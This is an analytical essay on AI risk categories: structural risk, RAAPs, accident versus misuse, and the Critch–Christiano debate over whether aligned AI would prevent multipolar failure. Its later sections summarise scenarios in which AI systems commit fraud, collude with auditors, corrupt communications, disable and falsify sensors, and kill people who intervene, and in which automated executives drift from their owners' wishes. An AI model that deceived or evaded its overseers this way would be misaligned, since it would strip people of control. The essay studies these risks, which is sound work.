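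*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses this problem of proof. It argues that states would want to give and receive assurances that their AI programmes won't compromise one another's security. One such assurance would keep the balance of power among major states roughly as it is. Another would allow the balance to shift, as long as no state's AI programme threatened the others' nuclear deterrents.

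The second-strike case also seems to lack a control loop, at least if the loss happens once. Suppose a breakthrough in sensors exposes every submarine. If engineers later found a way to hide them again, nothing in the breakthrough itself would expose them a second time. The loss may well create feedback, because a state that has lost its deterrent has a strong reason to build quieter submarines or more launchers, but that feedback would tend to restore deterrence and so reduce the danger.

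Other parts of the story may contain feedback that makes matters worse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points to "strong feedback loops" in AI development, since an early lead could help a state build more advanced AI and gain an advantage in other technologies. Fear can also reinforce itself. If A puts its missiles on alert because it fears B, B has reason to raise its own estimate of p. In both cases the feedback only reinforces itself, and a state that loses its early lead may never recover it.

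An arms race that lasted for decades would look much more like a RAAP if each state matched the other's new weapons after every pause, because the race would then have a control loop. Whether the nuclear case is a RAAP therefore depends on whether "the nuclear case" means a single loss of secure forces or a long competition to threaten and protect them.

AI might also make deterrence safer. *Out of the Loop Again* presents an optimistic argument that AI could make early warning systems more accurate, though it notes that very few scholars advocate automating the use of nuclear weapons. In the model, better warning would prevent false alarms from pushing p above the threshold.

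### Processes that do good

The two ideas also differ because some RAAPs are not risks. Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI safety should learn from high-reliability organisations, which the social scientists Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd LaPorte studied. Critch thinks control loops help keep such organisations going. An air traffic control centre's routines for catching errors may be an example of such a loop.

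Restricting the claim to harmful RAAPs easily fixes this. The restriction isn't arbitrary, because structure can also have benefits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that their perspective also opens up a new category for thinking about the benefits of AI.

Harmful routines may be harder to identify. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the organisations building AI may drift toward failure without negligence or malice. They could complete every safety process, including model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and still drift, because the drift works through those same processes. The argument draws on three past technological disasters, so its strength depends on how closely AI companies resemble the organisations behind them. If the argument is right, the same routine could keep an organisation safe for years and later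 hide its drift toward failure.

Whether harm from drift inside a company is structural also depends on what counts as one agent. Perhaps no single employee could stop the drift, but the company as a whole could. Shah and colleagues' definition mentions a change to one person or one AI system, but not to one organisation, so the harm would be structural by their wording. But an analyst who treated the company as a single agent would say that one agent could have prevented it.

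The same problem arises with AI systems. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that the actions of AI agents are often more correlated than those of the people they replace, because the agents are trained similarly. Suppose a thousand firms use copies of one model and all make the same harmful decision. If each copy counts as a separate agent, changing one would barely reduce the harm. If all the copies count as one system, its developer could prevent the harm by retraining it, so the harm would not be structural by Shah and colleagues' definition. In March 2026, *How are AI agents used?* described the structural risks of AI agents as mostly theoretical.

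### A perspective or a kind of event?

A deeper objection is that "structural" may not describe a kind of risk. Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk, so they think it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural. One can still ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it.

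A RAAP is something that happens in the world, like a price war, so it can't be a subtype of a perspective, which is a way of looking at such events.

People use "structural" in both ways. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short LessWrong post from 2023, David Krueger writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". Clarke and Whittlestone find this sort of claim confusing, though they allow people to define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important. They add that anyone who uses this definition should say so clearly and accept that the category has vague boundaries.

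Clarke later became more sceptical of the term. In a comment under the post, he wrote that things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. He accepted that one could call a risk structural when the cause is "mostly" incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" means and thought the extra abstraction did little except confuse people.

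A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suggests the same conclusion. The survey has a separate category for multi-agent risks, which arise from incentives or from the structure of multi-agent systems. One anonymous expert called such systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk. This is only one comment, but it applies equally to RAAPs, since competition between AI companies can make many kinds of harm more likely.

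Critch uses both perspectives and events, so the mismatch between the two is less serious than it looks. He explains the Production Web in two ways. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents destroyed humanity together, and none of them was primarily responsible. In the agent-agnostic one, competitive pressure produced processes that gradually excluded people from control. Critch thinks the two explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

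The agent-agnostic view is a version of the structural perspective that pays special attention to control loops, and a harmful RAAP is one of the things people can find by using that view. Not everyone uses "RAAP" this way, though. Gilbert wrote in another comment that the concept was meant to capture "some principled institutional relationship" between parts of society, such as markets and states, and a relationship is neither a perspective nor a process.

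### Which version of the claim survives?

The table below applies three questions to the main cases. A case counts as structural here if changing one agent would not change the outcome.

| Case | Structural? | Control loop? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition to produce in the Production Web | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the story |
| AI companies racing to lower safety standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
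| Avalanche on a busy slope | Yes | No | Yes |
| False claim spreading among AI agents | Probably | No, but it reinforces itself | Yes |
| One-time loss of second-strike forces | Yes, if states can't prove their restraint | No | Yes |
| Error-catching routines in air traffic control | Yes | Yes | No |
| High prices in a town with two petrol stations | No | Probably | Yes |
| Self-driving car that misreads its surroundings | No | No | Yes |

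The petrol stations show that a control loop isn't enough to make a harm structural. If each station responds to the other's price cuts, prices may recover from a brief disturbance. But the increase in the German data failed the removal check, so it was neither structural nor a RAAP.

The Production Web and the race to lower safety standards are the clearest examples of harmful RAAPs, because only they are harmful, structural and kept on course by a control loop. The slope and the one-time loss of second-strike forces are structural but not clear cases of RAAPs, so RAAPs and structural risks can't be the same thing. Every harmful RAAP in the table is structural, and this follows from the definitions. If a process gives nearly the same result after any one agent changes, its harm meets the condition for a structural risk. Harmful RAAPs are therefore a subtype of structural risk, provided that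 "structural risk" is a category defined by this condition and that both terms use the same idea of a single agent.

This result can change under a different definition of structural risk. Elsewhere in their paper, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose causes extend over enough time that people could in principle counteract them. Some of Critch's stories don't fit this definition. In a fast version of the Production Web, self-running organisations have made deals with almost every major company by day 150, before governments can coordinate a response. In another story, two sides in a war reluctantly keep building more lethal robots to target each other's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. Neither side wants human extinction, but both intend many of the deaths that lead to it.

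The looser claim that RAAPs are one way in which incentives and rules can produce a bad outcome avoids this problem. Critch writes that the structure of an interaction makes RAAPs more or less likely to arise, which places them between structure and harm. The claim holds whether the harm takes six months or sixty years, and whether or not anyone intended part of it. It also allows for structural harms that come about in other ways. For example, if submarines become easy to find, a better way of hiding them could remove the danger, at least until the next breakthrough in sensors. By contrast, if competition keeps pushing AI companies to lower their safety standards, persuading one company to raise them may help only until its customers leave.

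## Can one event be an accident or misuse and also part of an agent-agnostic process?

In the Flash War, a story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a technical fault starts a war that kills everyone. Two countries each develop AI that monitors foreign weapons, hoping to deter the other from attacking. In version 1a, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically against any perceived attack by destroying the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions and triggers the war. In version 1b, teams of people monitor the systems, with public instructions to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the same war follows.

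Nobody wanted the malfunction, so the war is an accident, and Critch accepts that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But the false alarm led to a war only because the countries had promised to answer an attack with annihilation. Critch says the RAAP behind both versions is this practice of deterring major threats with major threats. He adds that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call it a structural risk, since it comes from deep distrust and a lack of ways to de-escalate. He concludes that "harmful accident" and "harmful RAAP" are "not mutually exclusive event labels", and that they correspond to complementary ways of making bad events less likely.

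We can compare the two approaches using invented numbers. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance per year of raising a false alarm that starts a war. Over 50 years, the chance of war is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Better sensors that cut each system's yearly chance to 0.1% would reduce the 50-year chance to about 10%. If both countries gave up their promise of immediate retaliation, a false alarm could no longer start the war, however poor the sensors were. If only one did, the chance would still be about 40% with the original sensors.

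One country's restraint therefore helps considerably in this model, at least at first. A country that has given up its threat may start to fear an attack and restore its threat, which would raise the risk again. Critch doesn't describe this feedback, but without something like it, the Flash War is an accident with a structural cause and not clearly a RAAP. Replacing the machines with people also leads to the same outcome only because the people obey. A monitor who doubted the alarm and waited could have prevented the war.

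### The last step and the conditions behind it

The sensor fault is the proximate cause of the Flash War, and the mutual threat is a background cause. Specialists in system safety similarly distinguish accidents, which are unwanted outcomes, from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to them but haven't yet. The two countries' threats are a hazard for as long as they last, even if no sensor ever fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, recommends designing systems without hazards where possible, which reduces the need to control risk.

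The 2018 Uber crash, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an example of structure's effect on AI, had many background causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification of her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and it discarded the record of her movements at each change, so it couldn't predict her path.

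The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to hold back from emergency braking for one second in such cases and relied on the human operator to respond. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes:

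- Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), the NTSB's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions". The proximate cause is also open to some dispute, because the software was withholding the brakes in the same second that the operator looked up. Which of them one blames depends partly on which one expected to stop the car.

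The disabled emergency brake was a separate system that Volvo had built into the car. Uber's software switched the brake off whenever the software took control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The brake prevented the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably show the best the brake could have done.

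Accounts differ on why Uber disabled it. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. In its preliminary report, the agency said the purpose was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Rely on Humans to Brake in Emergencies* (2018).

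The claim about pressure to impress comes largely from seven current and former employees who spoke to Business Insider, which also saw internal documents. They alleged that senior leaders had been preoccupied with giving the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a pleasant demonstration ride. Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that this wish was part of the reason for turning off the brake. Khosrowshahi and the unit's head later played down the story in front of staff and implied that it wasn't factual. Business Insider disputed that suggestion.

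These explanations are compatible, since a car that brakes for no reason is both erratic and unpleasant to ride in. The pressure to impress plausibly contributed, but this has not been established, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe stated it more confidently than the evidence allows.

Even if the pressure was decisive, that would show only that this accident had a structural cause. Showing a RAAP would require evidence that other teams under similar pressure made similar choices, or that competition soon made cautious teams abandon their caution. Uber's response is weak evidence against a RAAP, because it shows that one firm could make its cars safer, although it did so only after a death. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency brake available while its own software was driving, which the NTSB said reduced the risk of testing.

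### Misuse of a published model

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a similar example involving misuse. Researchers release a language model, or the techniques for training one, because publication improves their reputation or because a journal or employer requires it. Someone else then uses the model to produce large-scale misinformation. The last step is misuse, since that person means to deceive people. The researchers' incentives are a background cause, even if the researchers wanted no harm.

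Kilian makes a similar argument about open-source norms, software developers' custom of sharing their work freely. He cites research showing that basic fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove all the safety guardrails from an open model. But he also cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that controlling the distribution of models would concentrate power in a few hands. Kilian treats openness as a matter of degree and thinks some intermediate level could prevent the worst outcomes while supporting innovation.

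Whether such a case involves a RAAP depends on how many groups could publish a comparable model. If one laboratory is a year ahead of the others, its decision not to publish might delay the misuse by about a year. If five laboratories are equally advanced and the first to publish gets the credit, each has a reason to publish first, and one laboratory's restraint changes little. The people who misuse the model may also be replaceable, but the harm still requires at least one of them to act.

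Misuse can also combine with misalignment. Critch quotes an example from the research group AI Impacts, in which an AI system gives a man called Bob a new option that is good for his business and for the values the system has acquired, but bad for everyone else. The outcome requires "both Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned". AI Impacts presents this as a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy. In a competitive market, someone else might well have taken the same option if Bob had refused.

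### Dividing the credit among causes

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, can express how much a structure and its triggers each contribute. The following example doesn't estimate any real risk.

Suppose a harm needs one background structure plus any one of k available triggers, and these k + 1 causes arrive one at a time in random order. The harm becomes possible once the structure and at least one trigger are present, and the cause that completes this pair gets the credit. A cause's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it gets the credit.

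The structure completes the pair unless it arrives first, which happens in 1/(k + 1) of the orders. Its share is therefore

k / (k + 1)

A particular trigger completes the pair only if the structure arrives first and that trigger comes second. Its share is

1 / (k + 1) × 1 / k = 1 / (k(k + 1))

| Available triggers (k) | Structure's share | Each trigger's share | All triggers together |
|---|---|---|---|
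| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 1.1% | 10% |

When a harm has only one possible trigger, it depends equally on that trigger and on the structure. When there are nine, each is only a minor cause because any of the other eight could take its place, just as any of the hikers on a busy slope could set off an avalanche. Removing one trigger would leave the harm possible, while removing the structure would prevent it.

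The shares assign credit under a model. They don't measure blame, because the calculation leaves out what people knew, what they wanted and what else they could have done. A saboteur and a faulty sensor would each get 1.1% if either could set off the same war. The structure's 90% also doesn't show who is responsible for the structure or whether anyone could have changed it.

The shares also depend on how an analyst lists the causes. Suppose the analyst counts the mutual threat in the Flash War as two causes, country A's threat and country B's threat, and the harm needs both. The two threats' combined share is then about 98% instead of 90% with nine triggers, and 67% instead of 50% with one, although the war itself is the same. If the analyst counts the mutual threat as one cause but leaves out the eight triggers that never occurred, its share falls from 90% to 50%.

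The NTSB also separates causes from blame, determining probable causes without assigning fault or legal liability. US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Its finding about the Uber operator therefore doesn't establish how much she was to blame.

### Does "structural" still sort anything?

If nearly every risk has structural causes, we learn very little about a risk by calling it structural. Kilian writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He cites Krueger and Clarke for the view that most are inherently structural, though Clarke and Whittlestone advise against counting structural risks this way in their post.

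One response is to narrow the definition of structural risk. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category", in which each risk often needs its own approach, and in a summary they describe them as harms where "no single agent is at fault". That condition would exclude the case of the published model, because the person spreading misinformation is clearly at fault, even if changing the researchers' incentives would have been the best way to prevent the harm.

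Dividing risks only by intent would also leave many of them unsorted. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in earlier documents, coded 35% of them as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other. The most common combination, at 18%, was people intentionally causing harm after a system's deployment, followed by AI systems unintentionally causing harm after deployment, at 14%. These figures depend on how the documents presented each risk and don't measure how likely the risks are.

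A better response is to ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk compared with other measures, as Clarke and Whittlestone suggest. Leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would probably have prevented the Uber crash, or at least made it much less severe, without any change to the market for self-driving cars. If five laboratories are racing to publish, persuading one to wait would reduce the risk much less. The RAAP label also covers fewer cases than "structural cause", because the outcome must still happen with different agents.

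Kilian responds in another way, by sorting structural causes into three classes according to where the trouble starts.

| Kilian's class | Where the trouble starts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | In the social, economic or political conditions around AI | Open-source norms that spread unsafe models; a race that leads a company to release an untested model |
| Antecedent AI system causes | In an AI system that changes those conditions | Social media algorithms that increase polarisation; better sensing that threatens nuclear deterrence |
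| Deleterious feedback loops | In effects that reinforce one another | Companies and states that speed up AI development for fear of falling behind |

The first two classes resemble Clarke and Whittlestone's AI risks with structural causes and "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. Kilian adds feedback loops as a separate class because they can turn a manageable problem into a persistent or growing one. One of his examples is the technological rivalry between the United States and China. In his account, US measures to keep advanced chips out of China led to a black market and sped up the development of China's own chip industry.

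Kilian's classes overlap, though. He calls the classification "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and writes that all structural risks involve complex feedback loops. The Flash War could belong to all three classes, since distrust comes before the weapons monitors, the monitors make automatic retaliation possible, and the resulting threats may increase the distrust. His framework is therefore more useful for finding the causes of one event than for sorting events into separate classes. His feedback loops mostly amplify changes, unlike Critch's control loops.

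### Krueger's objection to accident and misuse

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger argues that "accident" and "misuse" both misdescribe how an AI catastrophe would probably happen. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulation stops them. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to cause the disaster, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to humanity for a large personal benefit.

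Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to using "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, commented under the post that when a company releases a product, "accident" tends to assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

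Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also thought people could be to blame for accidents. If a driver closes their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop, Byrnes would still call the crash an accident. He noted that a presidential commission investigated the "accident" at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power station, and assigned plenty of blame.

Usage in other fields doesn't settle the question. One commenter in a longer copy of the thread wrote that road-safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Another replied that in aviation the word means roughly an unplanned and undesired loss. The early definitions by Amodei and colleagues and by Dafoe don't support Krueger's reading either, since neither limits accidents to harms nobody could have foreseen.

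Krueger's objection to the dichotomy doesn't depend on what "accident" implies. Byrnes wanted a simple way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does what they wanted. He found that newcomers often assume people mean the second. But he later agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for the risk of human extinction. His example was a war in which both sides use AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because the systems do what their generals want, which is to help win the war, and neither side need be a "bad actor".

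Other events seem to be both accidents and misuse. Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, considered someone who tries to use an AI to become a dictator but can't control it. He would call this an accident, because he thinks the person's goal doesn't matter if they have no ability to achieve it. This rule gives every such case a single label, but the label leaves out the malicious plan, which might have been the easiest thing to stop.

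### From intent to accident

In a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger also suggested a finer scale of five levels, which he had recently come across in law and called a good categorisation. The invented examples in the table apply these levels to a laboratory that publishes a model which others use for misinformation.

| Level | Krueger's description | What the laboratory knew or wanted |
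|---|---|---|
| Intent | Roughly misuse | It published the model so that people would spread misinformation |
| Oblique intent | A known side effect | It wanted recognition, but knew that people would spread misinformation |
| Recklessness | A known chance of a side effect | It knew this might happen |
| Negligence | It should have known the chance | It never checked, though a careful laboratory would have |
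| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | It had no reasonable way to foresee the misuse |

The three middle levels cover the people Krueger has in mind, who don't want a disaster but accept or ignore the risk of one. "Accident" is much narrower here than in most definitions of accident risk, because it excludes harms that developers should have foreseen.

The scale applies to one person or organisation at a time, so different people in the same event can be at different levels. The person who spreads the misinformation acts with intent, while the laboratory may have been reckless, negligent or neither. Analysts don't have to choose one label for the whole event, but they need to know what each person knew, which is often hard to find out. The scale was made for people, and it is less clear how it would apply to AI systems that knowingly cause harm.

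In the same thread, Krueger objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident. He found it hard to imagine that the engineers didn't realise disabling the brake would make the cars less safe, though he allowed that they may have felt their livelihoods were at risk. Clarke largely agreed and wrote that he would now say the crash "can partly be described as an accident". The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, but its report doesn't establish what each engineer knew or feared.

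People may also not realize that terms such as "recklessness" describe them. When another commenter proposed using the word for catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude the warning wasn't about them.

The scale also leaves out incentives, except where they excuse someone's conduct. Two laboratories could be equally reckless in publishing a model, one because its managers are careless and the other because a rival would have published something similar the next day. Replacing the managers might prevent the harm at the first laboratory, but new managers at the second would face the same pressure to publish.

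## Would aligned AI systems prevent these failures?

In the Production Web, the companies' software ends up working against the companies' owners. Suppose all of it had reliably done what the owners wanted. If humanity would then have survived, the story describes many simultaneous alignment failures. Competition would help explain why firms installed the software so quickly, but a good, cheap method of aligning individual systems would solve the problem, which would not need its own category of risk. If humanity would have died out anyway, the harm comes from how the systems and their owners interact.

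The replacement test changes one agent at a time, so it can't show which of these views is right about what would happen if all the software changed together.

### The exchange of 2021

In a comment under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, said she thought the stories described ordinary alignment failures, because the management assistants weren't aligned with the goals of their own users and owners. She gave two reasons why a world with many AI systems might still need extra research. Systems aligned with different people might interact wastefully, like herders who overgraze a common pasture. An aligned system might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, in which case it would have to be safe without losing much capability. But she didn't find either problem in the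 stories as Critch told them.

Critch asked how she could tell that the systems were misaligned, and whether she had inferred it from the bad ending or from a particular decision. If she could name a decision, he offered to explain how a system closely aligned with its owner could have made it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought it was up to Critch to say which decision by an aligned automated chief executive leads the companies in the story to stop using their resources for their owners. Critch had written that each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, and Christiano asked why a company would have that aim if its software served its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible. Competition therefore explains why the factories get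 built, but it doesn't explain who benefits from what they make.

Christiano considered two reasons aligned AI systems might not prevent these failures. Aligned executives might hand over to unaligned ones, in which case Kosoy was right. Or their companies might have to reinvest almost everything to survive, leaving less and less for people. Christiano didn't see why such a company couldn't accumulate resources about as fast and still let its shareholders decide how to use them. He also asked why an aligned executive wouldn't explain the danger to its board. If machines could secure electricity and materials for new factories, he expected aligned ones to put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for their owners.

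Critch answered by describing the boards in more detail. At first, the automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board's corrections help keep it aligned. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the executive to act without them more and more often. The executive may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it. Critch called this a bargaining failure, meaning that several parties fail to reach an agreement they would all prefer to the outcome they get. He conceded that he should have used the term more often in the essay, and pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle to such agreements.

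Christiano still called the executive misaligned. It keeps its owners satisfied with each decision while drifting further from what they want, which he considered a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He said the same of a system that takes its owner's property and returns it only if the owner checks every day.

His objection is strong against the final stage of the Production Web story. A board might accept less oversight for the sake of speed, but it's hard to see why an AI executive that understood its owners' wishes would go on to use up their drinking water. The objection is weaker against the earlier steps, where a board gives up oversight because of what other boards are doing and gets roughly what it asked for.

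Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by harming the society its shareholders live in, or by destroying a rival whose shares they also hold. Software that maximised the share price in these ways would harm the shareholders while doing what the company had asked. Christiano's argument requires AI systems to be aligned with the shareholders' interests as people, not just with the target a company sets.

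### Christiano's version of the story

A week after Critch's essay appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he called similar in many ways. It describes much the same economy but attributes the failure to misalignment in each AI system.

AI systems run factories, construction and investment funds, and they design weapons. People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment argument, so they judge the systems by results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt the communications that would have shown the loss of a city, then let the enemy take it.

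People fix each problem by checking more thoroughly. They penalise systems for frauds discovered later, audit the auditors and add cameras. This works for years, and by most measures people are healthier and happier than before. But machines gradually take over building and maintaining the sensors, and their only aim is that nobody reports a problem. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, replace the data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

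"Outer" in the title refers to a flaw in the training objective. Training rewards the systems for making things look good to people in hindsight, so they learn to pursue that. Christiano wrote in the comments that every machine in the story is misaligned. The story has no machine that tries to help people but fails because of how it interacts with the others.

Competition still plays a large part in Christiano's story. For a long time, people understand that they could shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. Christiano also accepted that people could have avoided the ending in several ways, such as aligning the systems, making deals in advance or having a sufficiently competent world government. He didn't present the story as his best guess. In it, alignment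 is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse than he expected.

Rohin Shah compared the two stories in an alignment newsletter. He thought each required failures of both coordination and alignment, and would not be very plausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe. Critch agreed. This is a considerable concession, because it means that good enough alignment would prevent the Production Web, or at least make it unlikely. Good enough coordination would do the same with existing alignment methods. They still disagreed about where an additional researcher would do more good. Shah favoured alignment, though he thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than the difference between the fields. Critch had argued since 2020 for more work on systems with many agents and many stakeholders.

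A later reviewer of Critch's essay thought it showed that some important problems have nothing to do with agency. But the reviewer thought the biggest problems involve agency, and that the essay distracts people from them.

### Is alignment all-or-nothing?

Critch and Christiano were partly using the word "aligned" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thought Christiano was treating it as a yes-or-no property. He argued that researchers will probably make systems more aligned without ever making them perfectly aligned, and that it is unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as 1. In his example, 1 raised to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10^−44.

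Critch didn't say what the 0.9999 would measure. If it is the chance that a decision does no serious harm, and decisions succeed or fail independently, then a system that makes a million decisions is practically certain to do serious harm at least once. If all the failures instead came from one rare flaw, which the system either has or lacks, the chance of no serious harm in a million decisions could stay near 99.99%. The calculation also leaves out correction. Even with independent failures, that chance would be about 99% if people caught all but one in 10,000 of the harmful decisions in time. The boards in Critch's story abolish checks of this kind, so his example fits the story better than it fits AI systems in general.

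Christiano was willing to treat misalignment as a matter of degree. He replied that the systems in the scenario are very misaligned, because they could do something much better for their owners, know this and don't care. In his view, the scenario is dangerous exactly to the extent that this is true.

Another commenter suggested that the dispute depends on how hard the meetings between board and executive are. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competition makes even two days too long a delay. If correcting the system takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned. The same discussion included the possibility of safety through constant vigilance, where people keep somewhat misaligned systems in check for as long as institutions give them time to do it. Christiano's story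 is a counterexample, because in it vigilance works for years and then fails.

A further comment described two systems that each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources, and that compete until the Earth is uninhabitable. Invented numbers show when this could happen. Suppose each of N systems can seize 50 units of resources, and human welfare, which starts at 100, falls by 100/N whenever one of them does. A system that gives human welfare a weight of w gains 50(1 − w) from seizing the resources and loses 100w/N. It therefore seizes them if

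w < N / (N + 2)

With two systems the threshold is 0.5, so a weight of 0.9 easily prevents the disaster. With 20 systems the threshold is about 0.91, so systems with a weight of 0.9 all seize the resources and human welfare falls to zero. Each system rates this outcome at 5, when it could have had one it rates at 90. With 1,000 systems, the weight must be above 0.998 to prevent the disaster.

In this model, each system needs to be more aligned when there are more of them, because each does a smaller share of the damage. This supports Critch, since a degree of alignment that is safe in one powerful system may be unsafe in a thousand weaker ones. But the model doesn't allow agreements, and at a weight of 0.9 all 20 systems would gain from a binding agreement to hold back. The commenter also thought that a system built to do what people would approve of wouldn't play the game this way, and that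 systems bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

Some writers doubt that partial alignment would be enough even for a single system. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the view that AI will advance in small steps, so that people can correct each system by trial and error and alignment needn't be perfect. The page offers little hope for this, and says its concerns apply whether progress is fast or slow. If that is right, competition between the companies in the Production Web would make little difference, because a single company's software could already be fatal.

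### What do human values cost a competitor?

Even if engineers know how to align a system, a firm might not use the aligned version if it is slower or more expensive. Much depends on the size of this disadvantage. In the market model with ten firms, it can be represented as a fixed percentage by which one firm outgrows the other nine each period if they pay for aligned software and it doesn't.

| Growth advantage of the one firm | Joint share of the other nine after 50 periods | Periods until the nine fall below half |
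|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | About 2,200 |
| 1% | 85% | About 220 |
| 10% | 7% | About 23 |

The process moves in the same direction in every row. But at 0.1% it is so slow that almost anything, such as a new law or technology, would interrupt it first.

Christiano thought the real disadvantage was tiny unless alignment turned out to be hard. People need only a small part of a rich economy's output to live safely and well, and a company that provides it can reinvest the rest. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose only about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. He added that taxes already move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

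Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about an early period in which speed matters most and organisations that care only about power grow quickly. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to value efficiency above everything else and builds fully automated companies. A pulls ahead, so B lets a similar subculture develop. Each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but they add up. The two subcultures then cooperate better than A and B do, because they want the same simple thing.

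Christiano asked why the subculture would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He also doubted that the subcultures would cooperate. Even if American and Chinese manufacturers both want to make as many goods as possible, an American firm that gives its methods to Chinese rivals loses business to one that sells its methods. Critch replied that highly automated firms might strike deals that benefit both sides, such as charging each other less. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since firms that served people could make the same deals.

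Nobody in the exchange resolved this or had measurements of the disadvantage of human supervision. The boards in Critch's story lose ground because meetings take time, so the disadvantage depends on how much faster the software is than its supervisors and how often the software needs them. Faster software would increase the disadvantage, and better alignment would reduce it, because a system that needs correcting once a year loses less time than one that needs correcting every day.

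### Could aligned systems arrange the cooperation?

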